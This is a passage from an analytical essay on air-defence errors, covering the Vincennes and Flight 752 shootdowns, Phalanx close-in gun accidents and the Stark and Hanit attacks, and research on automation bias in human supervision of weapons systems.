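Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then repeated the same mistakes in public, first announcing that the aircraft had been diving, outside its corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. A few weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his three claims with Fogarty's findings and showed that all were wrong.

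### What the screens left out

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* recounts that before the report appeared, Navy leaders had feared it would condemn Aegis. Leaks then put the blame on the sailors who misread the data. Crowe wrote that the system had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. All of this is true, but the system's design made some of the sailors' mistakes easy to make.

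Rogers and his adviser watched large screens that could show a track's position, course, speed and label but not its live altitude. To find the altitude, someone had to look down at a small character readout, and a single reading did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder window follow the selected track. Crowe added that the screens should indicate "ascending" or "descending", and that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

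The airliner's track number also changed in a way that could mislead the crew. Vincennes first assigned it 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, assigned it 4131, and the ships' linked computers kept the frigate's number. A few minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then called up 4474 would have got the wrong aircraft, and the tapes show that one operator did call it up, for five seconds.

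That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, which could explain the 445 knots in the ship's message, since the airliner had not exceeded 385. But the other aircraft was above 11,000 feet when the operator looked, so it does not explain the figure of 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that the computers had never given the same track number to two objects at once, which rules out a software mix-up but not someone looking up an outdated one. The consoles used by Rogers and his adviser did not record what either of them viewed, so nobody can settle the question.

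### Warnings that the pilot may not have heard

The crew treated the airliner's silence as evidence of hostility. Five of the nine warnings went out on the military distress frequency, and the briefing that ships received on entering the Gulf had told them that airliners would not answer there. Some of those five were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would have taken to mean his own aircraft.

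The other four went out on the international distress frequency, which an airliner could receive. Three came from Vincennes and described the aircraft by its course, speed and altitude or position. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the last, which Sides sent at about 06:53 and included a transponder code.

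Crowe called the pilot's failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent". Fogarty was less critical and thought the pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) found that the flight crew were properly qualified and found no sign that they were unfit to fly.

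The crew of Vincennes could not hear the pilot's calls to Bandar Abbas because the ship's one suitable radio was tuned to the distress frequency, and retuning such a set could take an hour or more. At about 06:54, as Rogers was turning the key, the pilot made a routine report that he was climbing through 12,000 feet. A second radio, at very little cost, would have let the crew hear that report.

### Time, data and the person deciding

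Rogers had known of the track for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he turned the key, and the reports of a descent had begun only 20 to 30 seconds earlier. Crowe and Fogarty both give this shortage of time great weight. He had little time to reason about the aircraft's intentions, but checking its altitude would have taken only a glance.

The size of the discrepancy shows this. One reported rate of descent was 1,000 feet per mile. An aircraft descending at that rate from 11,000 feet at 15 miles would be at 7,000 feet by 11 miles, but the readout would have shown more than 12,000. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, made the same point about Rogers's adviser. The adviser had a readout directly in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified.

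Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have mattered. Crowe doubted that one piece of information had settled the issue, and argued that Rogers would have had to treat an "assumed hostile" the same way even without the F-14 label. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he "might not have engaged". Rogers's behaviour supports Crist and Fogarty. At 20 miles he already had the F-14 label and permission to fire, but he waited because his crew had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. The only changes in the next minute and a half were the shorter range, which he had expected, and the false report that the aircraft was descending.

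Crowe's argument shows that the rules allowed a captain to presume an aircraft hostile until there was proof that it wasn't. Rogers, he wrote, had every right to suspect a link with the gunboats "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." Suppose an airliner would be carrying 290 people and a successful attack would kill 37, as on the Stark. By the calculation introduced for Patriot, firing is justified only if the chance of a real attack exceeds 290 / 327, or about 89%. If the attack would kill 400 sailors, the threshold is still 42%. The calculation gives passengers and crew equal weight, unlike a captain's duty to defend his ship, and Rogers did not believe he was choosing between them. But an order to assume that every aircraft from Iran is an enemy brings the crew close to concluding that an aircraft is hostile before they have weighed the evidence.

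Commander David Carlson of USS Sides judged that the same aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Fogarty lists his reasons: how far from Sides the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. Carlson did not think the aircraft was dangerous even if it was an F-14. Two of his crew had recognised it as a regular Iranian passenger flight and recalled telling the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

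Carlson had an easier task, since his ship was not in a gunfight and did not lie under the flight path. Another captain who heard the same reports as Rogers might well have fired too, and changing the adviser might have made more difference than changing the captain. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a new position, where he also had to talk to the regional commander by radio, and an inexperienced officer had taken over as anti-air warfare coordinator. Crist concluded that this removed a check on what the operators were reporting.

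Crist censured one officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names Lustig as the officer faulted for not verifying the information he passed to the captain. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn in a memorandum that accompanies another copy of the report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

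### The case against Captain Rogers

Carlson made his criticism public in 1989 in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. He argued that the shootdown was the culmination of an aggressiveness that Rogers had shown for weeks, beginning with a confrontation with Iranian vessels in early June. On this view, the cause predates anything the crew saw at 06:53, because a less combative captain would not have been chasing gunboats under an air route.

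In July 1992 John Barry and Roger Charles wrote in the Newsweek article "Sea of Lies" that Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, that no merchant ship had needed its help, and that the Pentagon had concealed this. Crowe denied a cover-up before a congressional committee but acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters. Rogers maintained in a book he wrote with his wife that he had defended his ship on the information he was given.

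Fogarty's findings support part of the criticism. He found that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, and that no merchant vessel had asked for assistance when the boats were challenging ships that morning. Iran also told the International Court of Justice in its pleading that the airliner was over Iranian internal and territorial waters. These points count against Crowe's 1988 statement that Iran had started the surface fight and must bear the principal responsibility for the deaths.

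The evidence does not show that Rogers broke his orders. The rules of engagement let a ship that had come under attack pursue the attackers into territorial waters as long as they remained an imminent threat. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him. The captain of the Elmer Montgomery also saw two boats manoeuvre erratically and appear to close, which partly supports Rogers's account. Whether light boats threatened a cruiser seriously enough to justify the chase is a matter of judgment, and Carlson's criticism is strong on this point. The regional commander asked at 06:39 whether the boats were leaving. If he had ordered Vincennes to let them go, the ship would not have been firing at them when Flight 655 approached, and Rogers would have been free to look at the air picture.

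### Ukraine International Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. The authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

According to the 2021 final report by Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew of a mobile missile launcher failed to realign it with north after moving it. Every bearing it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport looked like something flying towards the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the approval his orders required, then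 fired again.

A rule required approval, but one person was able to ignore it. On Vincennes, the computer would not launch until several people had pressed the right buttons. Here the safeguard was an instruction, and when the radio failed, nothing physical stopped the operator from treating silence as permission. If the system had needed a code or a second key from headquarters, the same communications failure would have delayed the launch.

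More time would have helped if the operator had used it to try the radio again. Correct alignment would have helped more, because the aircraft would have appeared where an airliner was expected. The coordination centre might also have recognised the aircraft as a departing passenger flight, but only if its staff knew the civil traffic and could allow for the false bearing. Iran was investigating its own forces, so this account should be treated with some caution. A Canadian government team that examined the evidence in 2021 found no sign that the attack was premeditated, but it considered Iran's explanation incomplete and held senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open.

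### USS Gettysburg

The Navy repeated some of the Vincennes errors 36 years later, with a more advanced Aegis and against one of its own aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, who control much of Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook an F/A-18F from the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet was flying as a tanker and that its two crew members watched the interceptor change course towards them. They ejected and survived. A second F/A-18 narrowly escaped.

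People approved the shot, so this was not a failure of automatic firing. As with the Tornado in 2003, the target was mistaken for a missile. A crew that thinks it is facing a missile believes it has only seconds to act.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. In an official statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means that a sailor who sees a mistake keeps speaking up until someone deals with it, whereas the officer on Vincennes who suggested the aircraft might be an airliner spoke up once.

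Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training to the causes. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to use it, so a little more time might have saved the aircraft. Yet the carrier group had launched the jet itself, and people within a few miles of the cruiser knew that a friendly tanker was in the air. Better sharing of information is therefore a more promising remedy than extra time. It would also have protected the second aircraft, whereas extra seconds before the first shot might not have.

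Officials called the loss preventable even though the group had faced continual threats during a nine-month deployment, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy asked why the crew had been so poorly prepared for pressure that everyone expected, whereas in 1988 Crowe had concluded that Rogers acted reasonably given the pressure he was under.

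### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. Early accounts blamed a Patriot battery, while later reports said a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. The later account is better supported, but it rests on press reports, which deserve less confidence than a published investigation would. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also refers to Kuwaiti friendly fire and reports, citing unnamed sources, that one of the pilots was shot down again over Iran about a month later.

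If a fighter did fire, Patriot's engagement modes had nothing to do with the losses, and the three jets are not further evidence against automatic firing. The first explanation was easy to believe because of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

Having a pilot in the cockpit does not guarantee a better look at the target, since the Kuwaiti pilot may have fired from beyond visual range. More time might have saved the F-15Es, depending on how far away he was and how long he had them in view. Better data might also have saved them, depending on their transponders and on what his controllers knew about American flights. Because three aircraft were lost, it also matters how much time passed between the first shot and the last, and whether anyone had a chance to stop the attack.

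## Close-in guns such as Phalanx, switched on and switched off

The Phalanx gun fires at missiles only seconds before they would hit the ship. If the crew leaves it on automatic, it may shoot at a friendly aircraft or hit the next ship in the formation, but if they leave it off, it cannot stop a missile that nobody has noticed. Navies have made both mistakes, and more people have died because the gun was left off.

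The gun has six barrels and fires 20 mm rounds from a mount that also holds two radar antennas and a computer. The mount needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working when damage has disabled other systems. The gun's short range limits the danger to aircraft. Patriot shot down the British Tornado at 25 km, while Phalanx opens fire at roughly 4,000 yards (about 3.7 km). A circle with a 25 km radius covers more than 45 times the area of one with a 3.7 km radius. The short range protects nearby ships less, because warships often sail within a few kilometres of each other.

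### How the gun selects and hits a target

GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a US Defense Department description, lists the steps the gun carries out by itself: search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, kill assessment and cease-fire. On most ships, separate equipment handles these steps.

The search antenna supplies each object's range, bearing, speed, course and altitude, and the computer applies several tests. It discards anything moving away from the ship. If an approaching object is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out whether it could still turn and hit. The object's speed must also fall between a minimum and a maximum, which the crew can adjust within limits.

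The course test can cover a good deal of harmless traffic. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and turning at ten times the force of gravity follows a circle with a radius of

300² / (10 × 9.81) ≈ 920 m.

A missile 3 km away could turn and hit the ship even if it were pointing well to one side. The software's actual limits are not public, but a rule designed to include manoeuvring missiles as threats will also include some passing aircraft.

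Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly jet with a working transponder would pass the same tests as a hostile missile on the same path at the same speed. The crew can query an aircraft with the ship's other equipment, but they must then stop the gun themselves.

According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an upgraded version in automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards (9.1 km) and engages at 4,000 yards (3.7 km). Other descriptions have it opening fire at about one nautical mile (1.85 km). A missile travelling at 300 metres a second is 30 seconds from the ship at 10,000 yards, 12 seconds at 4,000 yards and 6 seconds at one nautical mile. At 800 metres a second, it is less than 5 seconds away at 4,000 yards and little more than 2 seconds away at one nautical mile.

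Once the gun fires, its radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets. The computer measures the angle between them and moves the barrels to close the gap, a method called closed-loop spotting. An error of two thousandths of a radian, about a tenth of a degree, puts the bullets 3 metres wide at 1,500 metres, enough to miss a missile. A bullet leaving the barrel at 1,100 metres a second would take about 1.4 seconds to cover that distance, even if it didn't slow down. At 75 rounds a second, the gun will have fired about 100 rounds before the first one arrives.

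Closed-loop spotting corrects the gun's aim but not its choice of target. If the radar has locked on to the wrong object, the correction makes the gun more likely to hit it.

### Standby, manual and automatic

The crew controls Phalanx from a panel in the combat information centre or another near the gun. In standby, the gun has power but does not defend the ship until somebody selects another setting.

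In manual mode, the computer searches, tracks and recommends firing, and an operator fires. Nobody aims by hand, so this is semi-automatic in the sense used for Patriot and Aegis. In automatic mode, the computer also fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target, and moves on to the next one. An operator can still stop an engagement with a manual override. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the choice as firing "either autonomously or under manual command".

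A crew can also leave the gun in automatic but hold its fire, as the crew of USS Vincennes did with one of the ship's two guns on the day they shot down Iran Air 655. The gun is then ready but can't yet shoot. The risk is the same as with Patriot's standby launchers, because lifting the hold could amount to an order to fire if a target already meets the criteria.

Newer versions carry an infrared camera, which lets an operator see a target as well as its radar track. That could prevent a mistake with a slow aircraft or a boat. It helps much less with a fast missile, because the operator has only a few seconds to find the image, recognise the object and act.

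### Guns and interceptors on land

In 2005 the US Army sent a land version of Phalanx, which Defense Industry Daily calls C-RAM or Centurion, to Iraq to protect bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. A mortar shell follows an arc that no aircraft would fly, which makes it easier to tell from an aircraft than a target at sea, but helicopters and other friendly aircraft regularly fly low over a base. The land gun fires explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air if they miss, because the naval gun's solid tungsten rounds would fall on the people around the base.

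Unlike Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome, which fires missiles at short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground. A person often has time to approve the launch. A rocket fired at 45 degrees to a target 40 km away would stay in the air for about 90 seconds if there were no air resistance. Israeli soldiers have described giving the command to fire, but it is not clear from public accounts how the system is set during the largest attacks.

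### When Phalanx hit the wrong thing

On 10 February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the US East Coast and destroyed it at close range. The wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor. Even when the gun hits the right target, debris from an interception this close can carry enough speed and fuel to do serious damage.

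Phalanx must be able to keep firing at a missile it has already hit. This contributed to a death on 11 October 1989, during an exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. The Phalanx on the cargo ship USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

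Public accounts do not specify whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. They describe the second burst as the system's response to a continuing threat, which suggests automatic mode, but an operator in manual mode could also have accepted a second recommendation to fire. Either way, the system classified the falling wreck as a threat. The exercise organisers had also allowed another ship in the line of fire. Phalanx rounds can travel about 5.5 km, well beyond the range at which the gun is likely to hit a missile.

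An operator would have had little time to prevent the second burst. A drone hit at a height of 100 metres, for example, falls into the sea in about four and a half seconds. Keeping other ships out of the area would have been much more reliable than expecting someone to press a button in that time.

In the clearest case of an automatic error, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait on 25 February 1991. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the crew of the British destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a probable missile. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two ships. Jarrett's crew had already set the Phalanx to engage automatically, and it locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit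 Missouri but injured nobody.

Other accounts place the accident earlier that day, during a real Iraqi missile attack that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester defeated. The War Zone treats the attack and the accident as separate incidents and notes that Gloucester had left before the accident. Its version is more specific and probably right. If so, there was no missile to stop when Jarrett's gun fired. The crew had good reason to choose automatic mode, since Iraq had fired at the ships that day, but the gun fired at the chaff without anyone deciding to shoot.

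It is unclear how the chaff passed the tests. A drifting cloud is much slower than a missile, so the minimum speed should have excluded it. The gun may have reacted to the chaff cartridges while they were still in flight, or the crew may have set a low minimum. Either way, an operator in manual mode might have connected the new contact with the chaff Missouri had just launched and held fire.

Five years later, a Phalanx shot down an American aircraft after a person had given the order to fire. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6 from the carrier USS Independence was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the exercise tested how quickly the crew could identify the jet, then find the target behind it and open fire. The gun hit the A-6 instead, in clear weather.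 Both airmen ejected and survived.

An investigation found that Yūgiri's gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left the gun's engagement area. A person therefore started the engagement, but it is unclear from the order alone whether the gun was in manual mode or the officer released it to fire automatically. He may have known which aircraft was friendly and still given the order too early.

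How easily the officer could have avoided this depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. If the jet was flying at 150 metres a second, for example, the target would have been about 27 seconds behind it on the longer cable. On the shorter one, the gap would have been less than a second, and even a perfectly timed order would have been dangerous. The officer was hasty if the American figure is correct, but the people who planned the exercise bear much more of the blame if the Japanese figure is.

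### Guns that fired because of mechanical faults

Some accidents with automated guns are unrelated to target selection. In May 1994, sailors testing the firing circuit of a Phalanx aboard the cruiser USS Lake Erie at Pearl Harbor accidentally fired two rounds, but nobody was hurt. The sailors had not inspected the gun properly and did not know there were rounds in the feed mechanism.

In October 2007, a twin 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, a South African Army training area, and killed nine soldiers. South Africa's defence minister reported that the cause was mechanical, a broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun, and that the crew had been operating the gun manually. Some early coverage described a robot gun out of control, and writers still cite the accident as a failure of autonomous weapons.

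The military was describing an accident in its own exercise, so its account deserves some caution. But a broken pin explains how a gun could turn without a computer selecting a target. Unless better evidence of a software fault emerges, Lohatla should count as a mechanical accident rather than a mistaken automatic engagement.

### USS Stark and an empty seat

The attack on the frigate USS Stark on 17 May 1987 shows how a crew can fail to use a gun that needs only a change of setting. An Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at her in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking her for an Iranian vessel, and 37 sailors died. The Navy's formal investigation, released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), reconstructs the last minutes in detail.

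| Local time | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling the officer in charge |
| 21:01 | The ship's radar picks up the Mirage |
| 21:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks to warn it by radio; the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 21:04 | A sailor goes to look for the Phalanx operator |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles; nobody notices |
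| 21:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile; the tactical action officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The crew sends two radio warnings and prepares the chaff launchers; the Mirage fires again |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had ample warning. Briefers had told them that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Another ship had repeatedly reported the Mirage and described it as flying an attack profile. The standing orders stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Yet the tactical action officer expected the aircraft to fly past, and the watch was preparing to record its details for a report. When he finally sent another officer to the weapons control console, that officer had to wait for the ship's second-in-command to give up the seat.

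The sources disagree about how the Phalanx was set. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters three days after the attack that the crew had been switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. He said the gun was normally in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew placed it in standby at about 21:08. The U.S. Navy's investigators found that it was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual.

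The investigators' version is the most credible. They had testimony from the people in the combat information centre, while Brindel, by their account, was in his cabin until the first missile hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* quotes unnamed sources as saying that a Phalanx in manual should have sounded an alarm when its radar tracked the missiles, and that the Stark's did not. This puzzled officials at the time, but the investigators' version explains it, because a gun in standby would not have been expected to sound the alarm.

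Brindel had a sensible reason for avoiding automatic mode. The Gulf was full of civilian and military traffic, he regarded Iraqi aircraft as friendly under the rules then in force, and Phalanx could not identify whose aircraft it was tracking. That was a reason to use manual mode with an operator ready to fire, but it did not justify leaving the gun in standby with nobody at the console. Manual firing protects friendly aircraft, but it makes the ship depend on a particular person being present and attentive.

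Automatic mode would have removed that dependence, though it might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from about 30 degrees off the port bow. Stark's Phalanx stood near the stern and could turn 150 degrees to either side, so the missiles were approaching at the edge of its arc, with the ship's superstructure in the way. The crew needed to turn the ship to give the gun a clear shot, but they held course until the missiles hit. The Los Angeles Times article *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* also reports this failure to manoeuvre.

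The gun may not have been in good order either. It had intermittently failed a system test because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the barrels' elevation. Brindel knew of the problem, but his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in "Battle Short", a setting that overrides protective cut-outs. The crew had not fired it since 22 March because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. According to the U.S. Navy, the maintenance schedule called for a calibration firing in that time.

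The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, nevertheless thought the ship's combat system could have defended her if the crew had used it properly. His claim was about the whole system, which makes it easier to defend than one about Phalanx alone. Stark also had missiles, a 76 mm gun and chaff, and an officer who took the Mirage seriously at 21:01 would have had about eight minutes to turn the ship, fill the empty seat and prepare all of them. The time pressure Brindel described arose mainly because nobody had used those minutes.

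A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the tactical action officer, but the Navy reprimanded them instead, and both left the service. Captains who came to the Gulf afterwards, including Will Rogers of Vincennes, knew what had happened to an officer who waited too long. They also had clearer authority to fire first, which helped protect their ships from another Exocet but made it easier to shoot at an airliner by mistake.

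### INS Hanit

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile fired from Lebanon hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. Hanit carried the Phalanx gun and the short-range Barak missile system, both of which can intercept anti-ship missiles. According to Israeli accounts of the later inquiry, the crew had left these defences switched off or unready.

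They had two main reasons. The navy did not expect Hezbollah to have a missile of this kind, and the crew feared that the ship's defences might hit one of the many Israeli aircraft flying over the coast. The public accounts do not show how much each reason mattered, and some also mention faulty equipment. The fear of hitting friendly aircraft would probably have mattered less if the crew had known about the missile.

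As on Stark, the crew could have taken a middle course between automatic fire and no defence by keeping the systems tracking and requiring an operator to approve each shot. That would have protected most friendly aircraft, and a single subsonic missile might have left the operator just enough time to approve the shot. It would also have required an alert watch, and people are less likely to stay alert for a threat that their commanders have told them does not exist.

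The missiles that hit Stark and Hanit killed 41 people. The Phalanx accidents described above killed two, one of them through debris from a target that the gun had correctly destroyed. These totals are not error rates, and nobody can show that automatic firing would have saved all 41, but they do show that leaving a close-in gun off also carries risks. A captain can easily picture the danger to friendly aircraft because he can see them on the radar, while the missile that would justify switching the gun on may not appear until its last half-minute of flight.

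### USS Gravely's last-second interception

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that the missile came within a mile of the ship, whereas American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. It was the first time in the campaign that an American destroyer had needed the gun.

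It is still unclear why the longer-range weapons did not stop the missile. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defence official confirmed the interception but declined to explain. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that the missile may have flown low enough to avoid detection until late, or that the crew may have tried another weapon and missed. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* adds that US Central Command did not specify whether the missile had been aimed at Gravely. Phalanx's course test does not depend on the intended target, since an approaching missile meets the test if it could still turn and hit the ship.

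Lendon also reports, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, that the missile came within seconds of impact. At an illustrative speed of 300 metres a second, it would have covered the last nautical mile in about 6 seconds. A 2-second burst in that time would have used about 150 rounds.

None of these accounts gives the firing mode. Many describe Phalanx as automated, but its tracking and aiming are automated in manual mode too. The short time makes automatic firing plausible but does not prove it. A missile at that speed takes about 18 seconds to fly from 10,000 yards to 4,000, so an operator who had watched it approach could have been ready to fire as soon as the computer recommended it. Waiting two more seconds would have let the missile come another 600 metres closer, and at that distance even a destroyed missile can shower the ship with burning wreckage, as happened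 to Antrim.

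## Why supervisors fail to stop a wrong engagement

To stop a mistaken shot in automatic mode, a supervisor must notice the doubtful track, work out what is wrong with it and press a button before the missile leaves. In semi-automatic mode, the operator can prevent a launch by doing nothing. Yet the crew of USS Vincennes approved the shot at Iran Air 655, and the crew that destroyed the Tornado apparently approved theirs. Psychologists had explained much of this behaviour well before 2003. Hawley summarised their work in a 1992 paper that went unheeded, and Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) updated it for the Army in *The Human Side of Automation*.

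### Attention on a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss more contacts the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having volunteers watch a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw this. In results published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Shortening the watch from two hours to one would therefore have helped little, but Mackworth found that alternating half hours of work and rest prevented most of the decline.

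A Patriot crew may wait weeks for an event that matters. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, described the job in an e-mail as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who quotes the e-mail, thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay fully alert under those conditions.

Fading attention is nevertheless a weak explanation for the shootdowns of 2003. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had engaged a real missile the day before, and both Patriot crews saw the missile symbol promptly but failed to question it. Mackworth's results better fit the attack on USS Stark, where the watch had followed the Iraqi Mirage on radar but did not notice it turn towards the ship.

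### Following a recommendation without checking it

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the computer, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the computer has given no alert. An operator who approves a shot at a mislabelled aircraft makes an error of commission. A supervisor who lets an automatic shot at the same aircraft go ahead makes something closer to an error of omission, because nothing on the screen prompts the supervisor to step in.

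*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors by comparing people who did a simulated flying task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in full. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

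The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided group's last figure on wrong instructions is its total minus its other scores.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

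Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or map.

In the 1999 paper, the aided group had a better total score than the unaided group. The abstract describes the unaided group as outperforming the aided one, which is true only of the events where the aid failed. Aided users gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those events did twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. In air defence, one wrong shot can do far more than twice the harm of an ordinary mistake.

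These students underestimated the computer's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, but they still followed its wrong instructions. Skitka's explanation is that people do whatever takes the least mental effort, and that they try less hard when they share a task, even with a machine. If so, warning crews that their system can be wrong will not be enough to make them check it.

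Professional pilots made the same mistake in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire, and the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet they agreed on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

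### Regaining the picture

A supervisor who spots a problem must also understand it. This understanding, usually called situation awareness, has three parts: perceiving what is there, grasping what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Hawley and colleagues explain that switching Patriot to automatic mode hands control to the computer, so someone must later decide when to take it back. By then the operator may have stopped following individual tracks. Over months, operators who rarely control engagements themselves also lose the skill to do so.

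In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used a navigation task to test the short-term effect of leaving decisions to a computer adviser. When the adviser failed, participants who had let it decide took longer to make decisions themselves and understood the situation less well. Those who had made more of the decision themselves lost less awareness of the situation.

The delay matters because a supervisor who needs 15 seconds to work out what is happening cannot use a veto that expires in 10. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado engagement at under 10 seconds, whereas the RAF board of inquiry put it at about a minute, though the two may have started counting at different points. An operator who needed 15 seconds could still have questioned the symbol within the RAF's estimate, but would have had almost no chance within Hawley's.

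### Checking against the same faulty data

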